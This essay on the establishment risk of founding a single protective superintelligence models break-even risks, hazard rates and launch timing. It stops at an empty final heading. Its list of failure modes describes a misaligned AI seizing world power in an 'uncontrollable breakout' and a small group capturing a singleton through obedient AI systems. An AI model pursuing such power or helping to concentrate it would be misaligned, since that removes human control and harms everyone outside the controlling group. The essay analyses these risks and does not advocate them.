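# The risk of establishing a single protective superintelligence

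## What a protective singleton is and why founding one carries its own risk

A protective singleton is a hypothetical world order in which one superintelligent AI system, or one authority in control of such a system, has the power and the task to prevent existential catastrophes. The idea comes from the study of existential risk, a field that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord did much to shape. Its appeal is that a world with a competent singleton would no longer depend on every government and laboratory behaving well forever. But trying to found one could start a war or give control of the world to the wrong AI system or the wrong people. The expected loss from this one-time attempt is the establishment risk. Whether the attempt makes sense depends on how this loss compares with the dangers that a successful founding would remove.

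### Superintelligence, alignment and existential catastrophe

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, something "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The definition covers only ability, not the system's goals or who, if anyone, controls it.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals people intend it to pursue. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the people working on alignment have found it much harder than expected. McAleese gives Bostrom's main reasons: a system can be intelligent without having good goals, a pointless goal is easier to program than a valuable one, and almost any goal gives a system some reason to acquire resources. It also matters whose intentions the system follows. A system that does exactly what its operators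 ask is aligned with them, but that does little to reassure everyone else if the operators are a junta.

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. MichaelA's digest of part of the book, *What is existential security?* (2020), lists three forms: extinction, a collapse without recovery, and a dystopia without escape. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies harm on the scale of several million deaths as catastrophic and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. A war over a protective singleton could therefore be among the worst events in history without being an existential catastrophe, provided that the survivors could rebuild. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died in setting it up.

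### Singletons and how an actor could impose one

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

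The concept of a singleton is much wider than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also includes a moral code that spreads to everyone and enforces itself. A government of the whole Earth, however, would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton also doesn't have to meddle. Bostrom imagines a machine that people would hardly notice in daily life, because it enforces a few background conditions of security and leaves the rest to them.

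A singleton need not be benign under Bostrom's definition. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum much used by AI safety researchers, allows for one that obliterates civilisation upon coming to power. The word "protective" therefore adds the conditions that the singleton rests on superintelligent AI and has the task of preventing existential catastrophe. Founders could create a singleton that fully meets Bostrom's definition but does not have this task.

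An actor can impose a singleton on unwilling rivals only if it has what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, that an actor could have this advantage without using it. A human group might hold back, but Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be less likely to do so. Grace also notes that ability does not guarantee the advantage. The copies of an AI program could together outperform all of humanity without dominating anyone, because different parties control different copies.

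Readers of Grace's summary applied the concept to the years just after 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. One thought the Americans could have dominated the world by immediately attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. If people can't agree even with hindsight on whether a lead was decisive, a government will find it harder to judge its own lead during a race.

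### Why some people want one

The main argument for a protective singleton is that it could police every dangerous technology at once. Independent powers can get into situations that none of them can escape on its own, such as an arms race in which each side arms because the other does. Bostrom's examples range from races to build new weapons to a scramble for resources in space. A treaty usually deals with one such problem and lasts only as long as its signatories comply, whereas an agency without rivals could deal with all of them, including unforeseen ones. In later work Bostrom argued for states with global reach and extensive surveillance to keep devastating technologies from appearing, a position that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* describes as a wet blanket over political liberty and technological progress. McAleese goes further, arguing that an aligned superintelligence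 would by definition be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. But the definition covers only intelligence. Founding a singleton means also acquiring the power to do things like inspect every laboratory on Earth.

### State risk and transition risk

A protective singleton would mostly remove state risks, but founding one would add a transition risk. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates with the time spent there. For example, as long as nobody can deflect asteroids, the chance that a large one hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one does by 2029. A transition risk comes from moving to a new condition, as in the first launch of a powerful new technology, and does not generally grow with the time the move takes. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom, who uses the term "step risk", and gives AI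 as perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk. It refers readers to chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* and chapter 7 of *The Precipice* for fuller treatments.

If a state risk has a constant chance *h* of causing an existential catastrophe in any century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. McAleese cites Ord's estimate that all natural risks together come to about 1 in 10,000 per century, including about 1 in a million from asteroids. At a steady 1 in 10,000, humanity's chance of surviving a million years would be about 37 per cent. A transition risk *t* multiplies the chance of survival by (1 − *t*) only once. McAleese describes the creation of superintelligence in this way, with total risk jumping when the first system appears and then probably no longer rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because an aligned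 system prevents all later ones.

State risk is a reason to hurry. Transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait, because that depends on whether more time would make the step safer. Founding a singleton can involve both kinds of risk, since it could take years, and each month of a tense standoff between rival AI projects adds some chance of war. Establishment risk includes the extra danger from the first serious attempt until the singleton is securely in place, but not dangers such as asteroids that would have existed anyway.

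No one can measure the establishment risk by counting outcomes. Ord told Fitch that a scientist might want a thousand trials to pin down a one per cent chance, and that existential risks leave no room for learning from failure. He proposes using "evidential probabilities", judgements based on the best available evidence, and admits that these are far less certain. Every estimate of the danger of founding a singleton is a judgement of this kind.

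### Routes to a singleton

The least violent route is to outgrow everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative piece from a research group, starts from the premise that advanced AI lets an economy turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, so that growth keeps accelerating. Its simple model puts output at time *t* at

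Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate under this equation is *k*Y, in proportion to size, so a larger economy pulls further and further ahead of a smaller one. (The equation sends output to infinity at time 1/(*k*Y₀), which no real economy could follow; it serves only to show the mechanism.)

To outgrow the rest of the world, a leading country would have to start with more than half of world output, because the other countries could trade with each other and grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise that share above half, and counts the United States and its allies together as above half already. The more serious obstacle is that other countries copy what the leader discovers. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the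 rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and it is unclear whether any country would make that effort.

A quicker way to establish a singleton is to win the race to build superintelligence. Bostrom's 2005 note describes an agency that uses a decisive lead in AI to keep others from catching up. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the advocacy essay Situational Awareness, treats superintelligence as a decisive economic and military advantage and says that the survival of the free world is at stake in the race with China. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a dissent for Grace's reading group, doubts that a small team could gain such an advantage. He argues that new technologies usually spread, and estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.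 His objection applies much less to a large state or an alliance than to a lone company.

An actor could also use force before it has that large a lead, by conquering its rivals or wrecking their projects. Bostrom singles this out as costly and risky when the rivals have significant powers. He adds that trying to prevent a singleton can be costly and risky too.

The remaining route is agreement. Companies might merge their projects, a government might take them over, or states might set up a joint authority by treaty. Bostrom expects support for a singleton to build gradually if the problems that only a singleton could solve become more pressing. A disaster could speed this up, as the world wars did for the founding of the League of Nations and the United Nations. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which argues for decentralised alternatives, notes that in most hopeful scenarios for rapid AI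 progress, AI companies work closely with a government or are taken over by one. One route can also lead to another. Competitors in a race may merge their projects once they become frightened, and a treaty may need to be imposed by force on those who never signed it.

### Five ways a founding can go wrong

1. The system is misaligned. It gains the power that its makers meant it to have and uses it for goals that they did not intend. It may also seize that power before anyone has decided to found a singleton at all, the "uncontrollable breakout" that *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes as the standard bad scenario.
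2. The attempt leads to war. Rivals who expect to end up under somebody else's singleton have a motive to attack while they still can.
3. One group acts on its own and its action does the damage. It might try to shut down all competing projects at a stroke (a "pivotal act") and misjudge what follows.
4. A small group captures the singleton. The technology works, and the people in control of it keep it for themselves. Forethought considers a coup in the United States whose leaders have obedient AI systems run the government and much of the economy, and so need far fewer willing human subordinates than past usurpers did.
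5. The bid fails. The world survives without its guardian, possibly better armed and less trusting than it was.

Zweibelson (2023), a strategist at the US Space Command, describes a "singleton paradox" for military affairs, in which an AI singleton could either end war for all of humanity or set off a catastrophic war between those who have a working one and those who are trying to build one. The second possibility does not quite fit Bostrom's definition, because the owners of a true singleton could stop anyone else from building one and would have no serious war to fight. The dangerous period is earlier, when one side has a system that looks set to become a singleton and the others can still act against it.

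The harm from these failures varies widely. Misalignment or capture still produces a singleton, and the powers that would have made it a good protector make it very hard to remove. A war or a botched unilateral action can cause anything from a local disaster to extinction without producing a singleton at all. If humanity survives a failed bid, it still faces the state risks that the founders hoped to abolish, in addition to the harm caused by the attempt.

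### Where the founding ends and residual hazard begins

A singleton can also fail long after a successful founding. Its institutions may decay, its goals may drift, or it may meet a danger it cannot handle. The residual hazard is the chance per year of existential catastrophe after a successful founding. It is a state risk because it builds up for as long as the singleton lasts, and it is not part of the establishment risk.

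Some failures are hard to assign to either the founding risk or the residual hazard, such as when the founders give the system a subtly wrong goal and the harm appears only forty years later. The most important thing is to count each failure once, and it makes sense to classify failures by cause rather than by date. The wrong goal belongs to the founding risk because it was there from the first day and careful upkeep could not have prevented it. If the goal was right at the start and drifted later, the failure belongs to the residual hazard.

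Bostrom suggests that later failures would be severe because "all the eggs are in one basket." When a state ruins itself today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and better-run countries offer a model for reform. None of these remedies would work under a bad singleton, although a good one might keep a variety of societies within itself as a precaution. Bostrom also thinks surveillance and similar technologies could make a singleton perpetually stable. That would reduce the remaining risk from a good singleton but remove the last hope of escaping a bad one.

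Even a good singleton would need to keep the remaining risk of existential catastrophe very low. Ord, quoted by MichaelA, calculates that at a steady risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. MichaelA adds that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were small enough, since 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years. The break-even risk, at which founding and not founding a singleton offer the same chance of a good long-term future, depends on the total risk over the long run.

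## How much founding risk a lower later hazard can justify

The break-even risk comes from comparing two chances of survival. Suppose that a decentralised world, one with several independent powers and no singleton, faces a constant hazard rate h₀, the chance per year of existential catastrophe given survival so far. Its chance of surviving to year T is exp(−h₀T), the continuous version of (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Suppose instead that somebody founds a protective singleton today. With probability R, the establishment risk, the attempt destroys humanity's prospects at once. Otherwise the hazard rate drops to the residual hazard h₁, and the chance of reaching year T is (1 − R)·exp(−h₁T). The two chances are equal when R has the value

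R* = 1 − exp(−(h₀ − h₁)T).

Founding improves humanity's odds of surviving to year T if the establishment risk is below R*, but worsens them if it is above R*, because the later safety then doesn't make up for the risk of the attempt.

The table below uses made-up hazards of 0.2 per cent a year without a singleton and 0.02 per cent with one.

| Horizon | Survival without a founding | Survival after a successful founding | Break-even risk |
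|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 90% | 99% | about 9% |
| 100 years | 82% | 98% | about 16% |
| 1,000 years | 14% | 82% | about 83% |

The horizon and the reduction in hazard are multiplied together in the exponent, so doubling either has the same effect. But the reduction can't exceed h₀, while the horizon has no upper limit. Even a singleton with no residual hazard would raise the break-even risk over a century only from 16 to 18 per cent. Over 10,000 years the break-even risk is practically 100 per cent, because the decentralised world has only about a two in a billion chance of lasting that long, and founding a singleton gives better odds at almost any founding risk. A minister who thinks about the next 50 years would therefore reject a founding risk of 30 per cent, and a philosopher who thinks about the next 10,000 would accept it, even if they agreed on every hazard.

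One way to avoid choosing a date is to count all the years humanity can expect to survive. At a constant annual hazard *h* this is 1/*h* years, so 500 years at 0.2 per cent and 5,000 at 0.02 per cent. With these hazards, founding breaks even at a founding risk of R* = 1 − h₁/h₀ = 90 per cent. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses a similar count, taken from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. If every century has value *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent per century the future is worth four centuries like this one, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth nearly a thousand.

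When the measure is expected years of survival, the break-even risk also depends on dangers that the singleton can't remove. Cutting the hazard from 1 per cent a year to 0.82 per cent is the same absolute reduction as in the table, and the formula for survival to a fixed date gives the same break-even risk. But humanity's expected future grows only from 100 years to about 122, so the break-even risk is 18 per cent instead of 90. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists ignoring such background risk among the errors in arguments for reducing existential risk. Its example is a biosecurity programme that other researchers had estimated would cost between 12 cents and 5 dollars per year of life saved. At a total existential risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between 50 and 200 dollars, because many of the people saved from a plague would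 be lost to something else. Thorstad also objects to the assumption that the population stays large for as long as humanity survives. If it shrinks, distant centuries hold fewer people, and long horizons favour a founding less strongly.

### If the decentralised hazard changes

A constant hazard is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the decentralised hazard decays as h₀·exp(−λt), so that it totals h₀/λ over all future time. If h₀ is 0.2 per cent and λ is 2 per cent a year (again made up), the hazard halves about every 35 years and adds up to 0.1. Even if a singleton carried no risk after its founding, the founding risk it could justify would then be at most 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent, over any time horizon.

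A singleton with a small but permanent residual hazard does worse. If that hazard is 0.02 per cent a year, the break-even founding risk peaks at about 6.5 per cent for a horizon of roughly 115 years, when the decentralised hazard has fallen to the same level. For horizons beyond about 500 years, the break-even risk is negative, which means that even a risk-free founding would reduce the chance of survival. This comparison may understate the case for a singleton, because its hazard might also fall. Still, anyone who expects a decentralised world to learn from experience needs a reason to expect a singleton to learn at least as fast.

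The singleton also has to last. If it broke up after 200 years and the old hazard of 0.2 per cent returned, the break-even risk would stay at about 30 per cent for any longer horizon. Thorstad asks whether we should imagine that institutions founded today to fight risk will still exist, or have descendants, millions of years from now. The perpetual stability that Bostrom thinks possible would partly answer that question.

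The decentralised hazard could also rise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an extinction hazard that grows in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth in consumption adds the same amount to the hazard every year. If the hazard started at 0.2 per cent and gained 0.002 percentage points a year, the break-even risk over a century would be about 24 per cent instead of 16. In another version, the hazard rises towards a fixed ceiling. The paper acknowledges that a society alarmed by the danger might spend enough on safety to make the hazard fall, unless something like a lack of coordination prevented it.

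### The time of perils

The idea that risk is high now but will soon fall goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations passing through a "time of perils" once their technology could destroy them. Ord holds a version of this view, attributing the danger to humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom. He describes humanity as a collective agent in its infancy that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity as it matures. If he is right about the direction of risk, the hazard will fall without a singleton, and the case for a risky founding depends on how long the time of perils lasts.

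Thorstad shows that a long time of perils weakens the case for modest safety work in the present century. He assumes a risk of 20 per cent per century during the perils and 0.1 per cent afterwards, and then values an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the perils last two centuries, the action is worth about 16 centuries like the present one. If they last 20, it is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably die out later in the perils anyway. However, a long time of perils strengthens the case for gambling on a founding that would end them at once. Two centuries at 20 per cent leave a 64 per cent chance of getting through, so a founding that skipped them would break even at a risk of 36 per cent. If the perils would last ten centuries, it would break even at about 89 per cent.

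But Thorstad thinks that the hypothesis is probably false. He argues that the technological progress that makes the present dangerous should make the future more dangerous, unless humanity learns to manage it, and he finds the reasons for expecting humanity to do so too weak. Settling other planets would mainly protect against natural disasters, which are a tiny part of the total risk. His reply to the appeal to wisdom also applies to singletons. Several countries already hold at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so merging all countries into one actor would make the group that each of these cares about at most 20 times larger. Avoiding extinction would then matter up to 20 times as much to the decision-maker, which he considers far too little to produce the fall in risk that the hypothesis requires.

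This underrates what unification could do, because a singleton would end arms races as well as enlarging the constituency. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity capable of managing existential risks, because the conceptual and empirical questions are too large for one paper. His objections therefore support a constant or rising h₀, which helps the case for a founding, but an advocate who relies on them still has to explain how a singleton could achieve a low h₁.

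The most developed argument for a falling hazard comes from economics. In Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model, growth first raises risk, then lowers it by making people rich enough to pay for safety. The resulting hump is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists draw for pollution. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for the time of perils, but objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about risk from technology.

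Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, believe that their revised model meets this objection. Technology A grows at a steady rate, and a planner chooses the share *x* of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, giving up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β,

where δ̄, α and β are positive constants and β is greater than both α and 1. Better technology is more dangerous if nothing else changes, but a richer society can afford a lower *x*. At first the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rises. Later, an extra unit of consumption adds little to welfare while a catastrophe would destroy a great deal, so the planner cuts *x* fast enough to bring the hazard down. Long-run survival is possible only if the total hazard over all time is finite. In this model that requires the marginal value of consumption to fall quickly enough as people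 get richer: the standard measure of this, γ, must be above 1.

In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 per cent, so a flawless singleton founded today would break even at a founding risk of about 35 per cent, far above the 9.5 per cent in the earlier example. The break-even risk is this high because the hazard declines slowly. With their parameters, it eventually falls by only 0.4 per cent a year and takes more than 170 years to halve. Someone who accepts the whole argument for a time of perils could therefore still justify a very dangerous founding.

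The weak point is the assumption that one planner sets safety policy for all of civilisation. Such a planner already looks rather like a singleton, so the 65 per cent may describe a well-coordinated world better than a decentralised one. Safety is a global public good, as Thorstad notes, and even the largest countries would rather leave the expense to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their results. If independent powers do much worse than the planner, the break-even founding risk is higher. But if treaties could bring them close to the planner's policy, much of the benefit would be available without founding a singleton.

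Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on existential risk, questioned whether risk per century is the right unit. Replying under *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the mistakes, he argued that much of the danger may come from transitions. He compared a transition to putting up a sail, when a sailor risks being washed overboard until the job is done. A critic answered that nuclear weapons had become a permanent danger, and that a later arrangement might leave a steady risk of, say, 1 per cent. Cotton-Barratt agreed about nuclear weapons but thought that most AI risk was better understood as transition risk. In his view, either some reachable arrangement of society drives risk very low or the future will probably not be very large. The important question for decisions is whether humanity has any real chance of reaching such an arrangement, even if it is more likely to fail.

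If he is right, the break-even founding risk does not depend on how much time passes. Suppose that humanity faces five dangerous transitions, each with a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a singleton would halve each risk. The break-even founding risk would be 1 − (0.96/0.98)⁵, or just under 10 per cent, whether the transitions took 50 years or 5,000. But founding the singleton is itself a transition, and merely replacing five moderate risks with one large one would gain nothing.

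Thorstad's remaining objection concerns cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a long period. Thorstad points out that a tiny change in cumulative risk can require an enormous change in the risk per century. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must be under about two in a million per century. A residual hazard of 0.02 per cent a year is about 2 per cent per century, roughly ten thousand times too high. A singleton like the one in the table would give humanity several thousand more years, which is a large benefit, but anyone who justifies founding it by the billions of years to come must show that it could reduce the risk far below 2 per cent per century.

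### What published estimates imply

Ord's estimate of existential risk, one in six over a hundred years, corresponds to a hazard of about 0.18 per cent a year, close to the h₀ of the table. His estimate includes 10 per cent from AI, 3.3 per cent from engineered pathogens and 0.1 per cent each from nuclear war and climate change. Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made and debated predictions in 2022, were much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. A post by Rose Hadshar, written with the institute, gives the forecasts by cause. The AI experts put the risk from AI at 3 per cent,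 and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters also gave nuclear war 0.074 per cent and engineered pathogens 0.01 per cent.

AI risk needs to be separated from the other causes of h₀ because founding a protective singleton includes creating superintelligent AI. If most AI risk comes from that step, the founding incurs the risk, and including it in h₀ would wrongly count it as a danger the singleton prevents. A successful singleton could still stop later, more careless AI projects, so some of the AI risk in a decentralised world belongs in the comparison. The table below gives the break-even founding risk with and without AI risk in h₀, for a singleton with a residual hazard of 0.02 per cent a year.

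| Estimate | All causes | AI | Everything else | Break-even risk, all causes | Break-even risk without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, to 2120 | 16.7% | 10% | about 7.4% | 15% | 5.5% |
| Tournament experts, to 2100 | 6% | 3% | about 3% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, to 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | about 0.6% | below zero | below zero |

The figures for everything else and the break-even risks are rough calculations from the published medians, which come from different groups of forecasters and do not add up exactly. The superforecasters' total is about 0.013 per cent a year, which is lower than the hazard that would remain under this singleton. By their estimates, humanity would therefore be better off without it even if founding it carried no risk. The definitions also differ, since Ord counts every kind of existential catastrophe, while the tournament counted only a fall in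 population below 5,000.

Over the next century, a founding risk of 10 per cent would be acceptable only on Ord's estimate with all AI risk included. The other estimates in the table could justify it only if we counted risks well beyond the next century, for which nobody has published a well-supported forecast.

The forecasts may also be too low for this purpose because they include futures in which advanced AI never arrives and no one has to decide whether to found a singleton. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey that asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI able to do all human work, arrives by 2070. Those who answered raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and put the risk by 2200 at 3 per cent.

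There is little evidence about whose estimates to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, but accuracy on near-term questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting existential catastrophe. Estimates can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. A commenter on the institute's announcement cited a survey in which members of the public gave estimates a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, but nobody had yet tested this. The published estimates Hadshar lists for the probability of extinction from AI alone range from 0.0005 per cent by 2120 to 5.8 per cent by 2070.

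A newer model, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), concentrates the danger in a much shorter period. It divides the hazard of rapid AI development into a state part, from operating systems at a given level of capability, and a step part, from moving quickly to a higher level. In the baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if nobody slows development. Each part contributes half of the hazard, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months. A pause would stop the step hazard, while the state hazard would continue but shrink as safety research progressed. The 75 per cent is a calibration choice, so it is not independent evidence that the danger is that large. If the danger were that large, a founding that removed all the state hazard but none of the step hazard would break even at a founding risk of 50 per cent. A high enough hazard over months can therefore justify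 as much founding risk as a lower hazard over centuries.

### Captured and stagnant futures

So far the comparison has had only two outcomes, a good future and none. A singleton captured by a small group might leave people alive, fed and even fairly content, with no say in how the world is run. If such a future is worth a fraction *c* of a good one, then capture counts as a loss of 1 − *c*, and the establishment risk becomes

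R = p(destruction) + (1 − c)·p(capture).

With a break-even risk of 16 per cent and no chance of destruction, founders could accept a 33 per cent chance of a captured future that is half as good as a free one. They could accept only 16 per cent if a captured future were worth nothing, and less if it were worse than extinction, which would make *c* negative. Thorstad avoids these complications by treating every existential catastrophe as extinction, partly because the value that remains after other kinds may be small. This simplification is reasonable for asteroid impacts but doubtful for risks from governments.

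Even a successful founding is worth less if it leads to stagnation. Suppose that the singleton keeps everyone safe but allows so little change that the future is worth only 90 per cent of what it would be worth in a free world. The break-even risk over a century then drops from 16 to about 7 per cent, and it reaches zero if the future is worth a little under 84 per cent. Stagnation may not even be safe, because a singleton that froze technology while any deadly danger remained would make that danger permanent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower there, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one of them would probably end in catastrophe. In the 2025 version of their paper, they find that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is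 typically above zero.

A decentralised world can also lose much of its value. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Bostrom's category of existential risk in which evolutionary development slowly erodes our potential or even our core values. In the extreme case, civilisation keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it, which Bostrom calls a "Disneyland with no children". Critics who count stagnation against a singleton should therefore also count the value that competition might destroy in a decentralised world. If each future would lose a tenth of its value in this way, the two losses cancel and the break-even risk returns to its original level.

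### If only existing people count

Many people care much more about those now alive than about generations that may never exist, so their horizon is a human lifetime. Suppose that the average person has 40 years left. With the hazards in the first table, a founding risk of about 7 per cent breaks even if the aim is to be alive in 40 years. If the aim is to preserve years of life, the break-even risk falls to about 3.5 per cent, because a failed founding takes all 40 years, while a later catastrophe takes only those that remain. Most of the benefit of a safer world would go to people who are not yet born.

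The exception is a singleton that also lengthens lives. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post, describes a result by the economist Chad Jones that even unlimited wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, but people might accept more risk if AI helped them to live longer. If a successful founding doubled people's remaining 40 years of life, the break-even risk would rise from 3.5 per cent to about 52 per cent. That figure assumes that the longer lives depend on the founding. If a decentralised world would develop the same medicine, the longer lives don't count in the singleton's favour. If it would do so 20 years later, they count only for people who would have died in the meantime. Binder and Bostrom have used timing models to address the separate question of how long such people should wait before an attempt.

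## How long to wait before making the attempt

The break-even risk shows whether founding a protective singleton now is better than never founding one. But founders may also be able to wait while researchers make the attempt safer, though the world stays exposed to its ordinary hazards in the meantime. Founding one now can therefore be much better than never founding one and still be worse than waiting.

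### Binder's model

Binder's 2021 model includes little beyond this trade-off. Humanity faces a background hazard rate *h* and can build a superintelligent system at any time *t*. With probability r(t), the system is misaligned and everyone dies. Otherwise, humanity achieves its full potential and the old hazards no longer matter. The only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

Let S(t) = exp(−ht) be the chance that humanity survives until *t* without the system, so that S′ = −hS. A launch at time *t* then gives a good outcome with probability

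P(t) = S(t)·(1 − r(t)).

The derivative is P′ = S·[−r′ − h(1 − r)]. Waiting helps as long as the bracket is positive, and the best moment comes when

−r′/(1 − r) = h.

The left side is the proportional gain in the odds of a safe launch from a little more safety work, and the right side is the proportional loss of survival from the delay. If the transition risk falls as r₀·exp(−kt), then −r′ equals *kr*, and the risk to accept is

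r* = h/(h + k).

The starting risk r₀ does not affect r*, only how long humanity must wait for the risk to fall to r*, which is ln(r₀/r*)/k years. The table uses an illustrative starting risk of 20 per cent and an illustrative *k* of 10 per cent a year.

| Background hazard per year | Risk to accept | Wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.2% | about 2% | 23 years | 94% |
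| 1% | about 9% | 8 years | 84% |

An immediate launch would give 80 per cent in every row. The middle row has the same background hazard as the made-up decentralised world of the previous section, where founders could justify a risk of 16 per cent over a century. That limit was right for a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, founders who launch when the risk reaches 16 per cent give up most of what they could have gained by waiting.

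At a hazard of 0.1 per cent, launching 20 years too early lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than four percentage points, while launching 20 years too late lowers it by about one. At a hazard of 1 per cent, launching 20 years too late gives a lower chance of a good outcome than launching immediately.

If the background hazard never falls below some positive level, humanity should eventually launch the system however dangerous it is. Waiting for even a perfectly safe system is worse than launching at once if the chance of surviving the wait is below 1 − r₀, where r₀ is the risk of launching at the start. If r₀ is 20 per cent, the longest sensible wait is about 22 years at a background hazard of 1 per cent a year and 223 years at 0.1 per cent.

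The weakest assumption is that risk falls smoothly and exponentially. It implies that getting from 2 per cent to 1 takes the same seven years as getting from 20 to 10. If the risk instead fell by one percentage point every year, the best policy at either hazard would be to wait the full 20 years until the risk reached zero. Progress could also stall for a decade and then resume. Binder notes that the condition identifies only a local optimum, so a launch that looks right during the stall may be worse than waiting for progress to resume.

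An older calculation in *Differential technological development: some early thinking*, based on a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce total exposure to the worst risks, because the world would spend less time facing risks other than AI. In Binder's terms, this holds only if the years lost by speeding up would have brought little safety progress.

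### Actors who fear for themselves

Few governments would use humanity's hazard rate in this calculation. They care about their own survival, or that of their people and ideals, and many things could destroy a state without destroying humanity. Binder suggests that a government threatened by nuclear war might estimate its own *h* at about 1 per cent a year even in fairly peaceful times. It would then accept a transition risk of about 9 per cent, although the best level for humanity is about 1 per cent.

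Binder concludes that sharing safety techniques can raise total risk. Suppose the risk is 12 per cent and nobody dares to launch. Researchers then publish a technique that cuts it to 8 per cent. A frightened government launches at once, although humanity would do better to wait another 21 years.

The conclusion depends on what the government would have done without the technique. If its risk was falling by 10 per cent a year anyway, it would have reached its threshold in under three years and launched at 9 per cent, which is worse than launching at 8 per cent. Publication does harm only if the extra time would have been useful, for instance if the war scare had passed or the rivals had reached an agreement. This possibility is a reason to pair safety research with diplomacy, but only a weak reason to keep the research secret.

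### Growth against extinction

In Chad Jones's 2024 model, which Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) summarises for non-economists, a planner chooses how long to run AI. While it runs, the economy grows unusually fast and humanity faces a constant annual risk of extinction. Both the growth and the risk stop when the planner switches it off.

In the simplest case, the planner maximises exp(−δT)·u(c). Here δ is the annual risk of extinction, *T* is the number of years AI runs, *c* is the level of consumption reached and *u* is its value to people, with extinction counted as zero. The planner should stop when another year's growth would raise *u* by a smaller proportion than δ. The following examples assume, for illustration, growth of 10 per cent a year, an annual risk of 1 per cent and a present *u* of 6. If *u* rises with the logarithm of consumption, AI should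 run for 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with *u* equal to 7 − 1/c and *c* starting at 1, AI should run for four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on whether AI also lengthens lives and on how much rich people gain from becoming richer, which nobody has measured at such levels of wealth. Establishing a single protective superintelligence is different because the main danger comes from the step itself, and switching the system off later may be impossible.

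### Bostrom's risky operation

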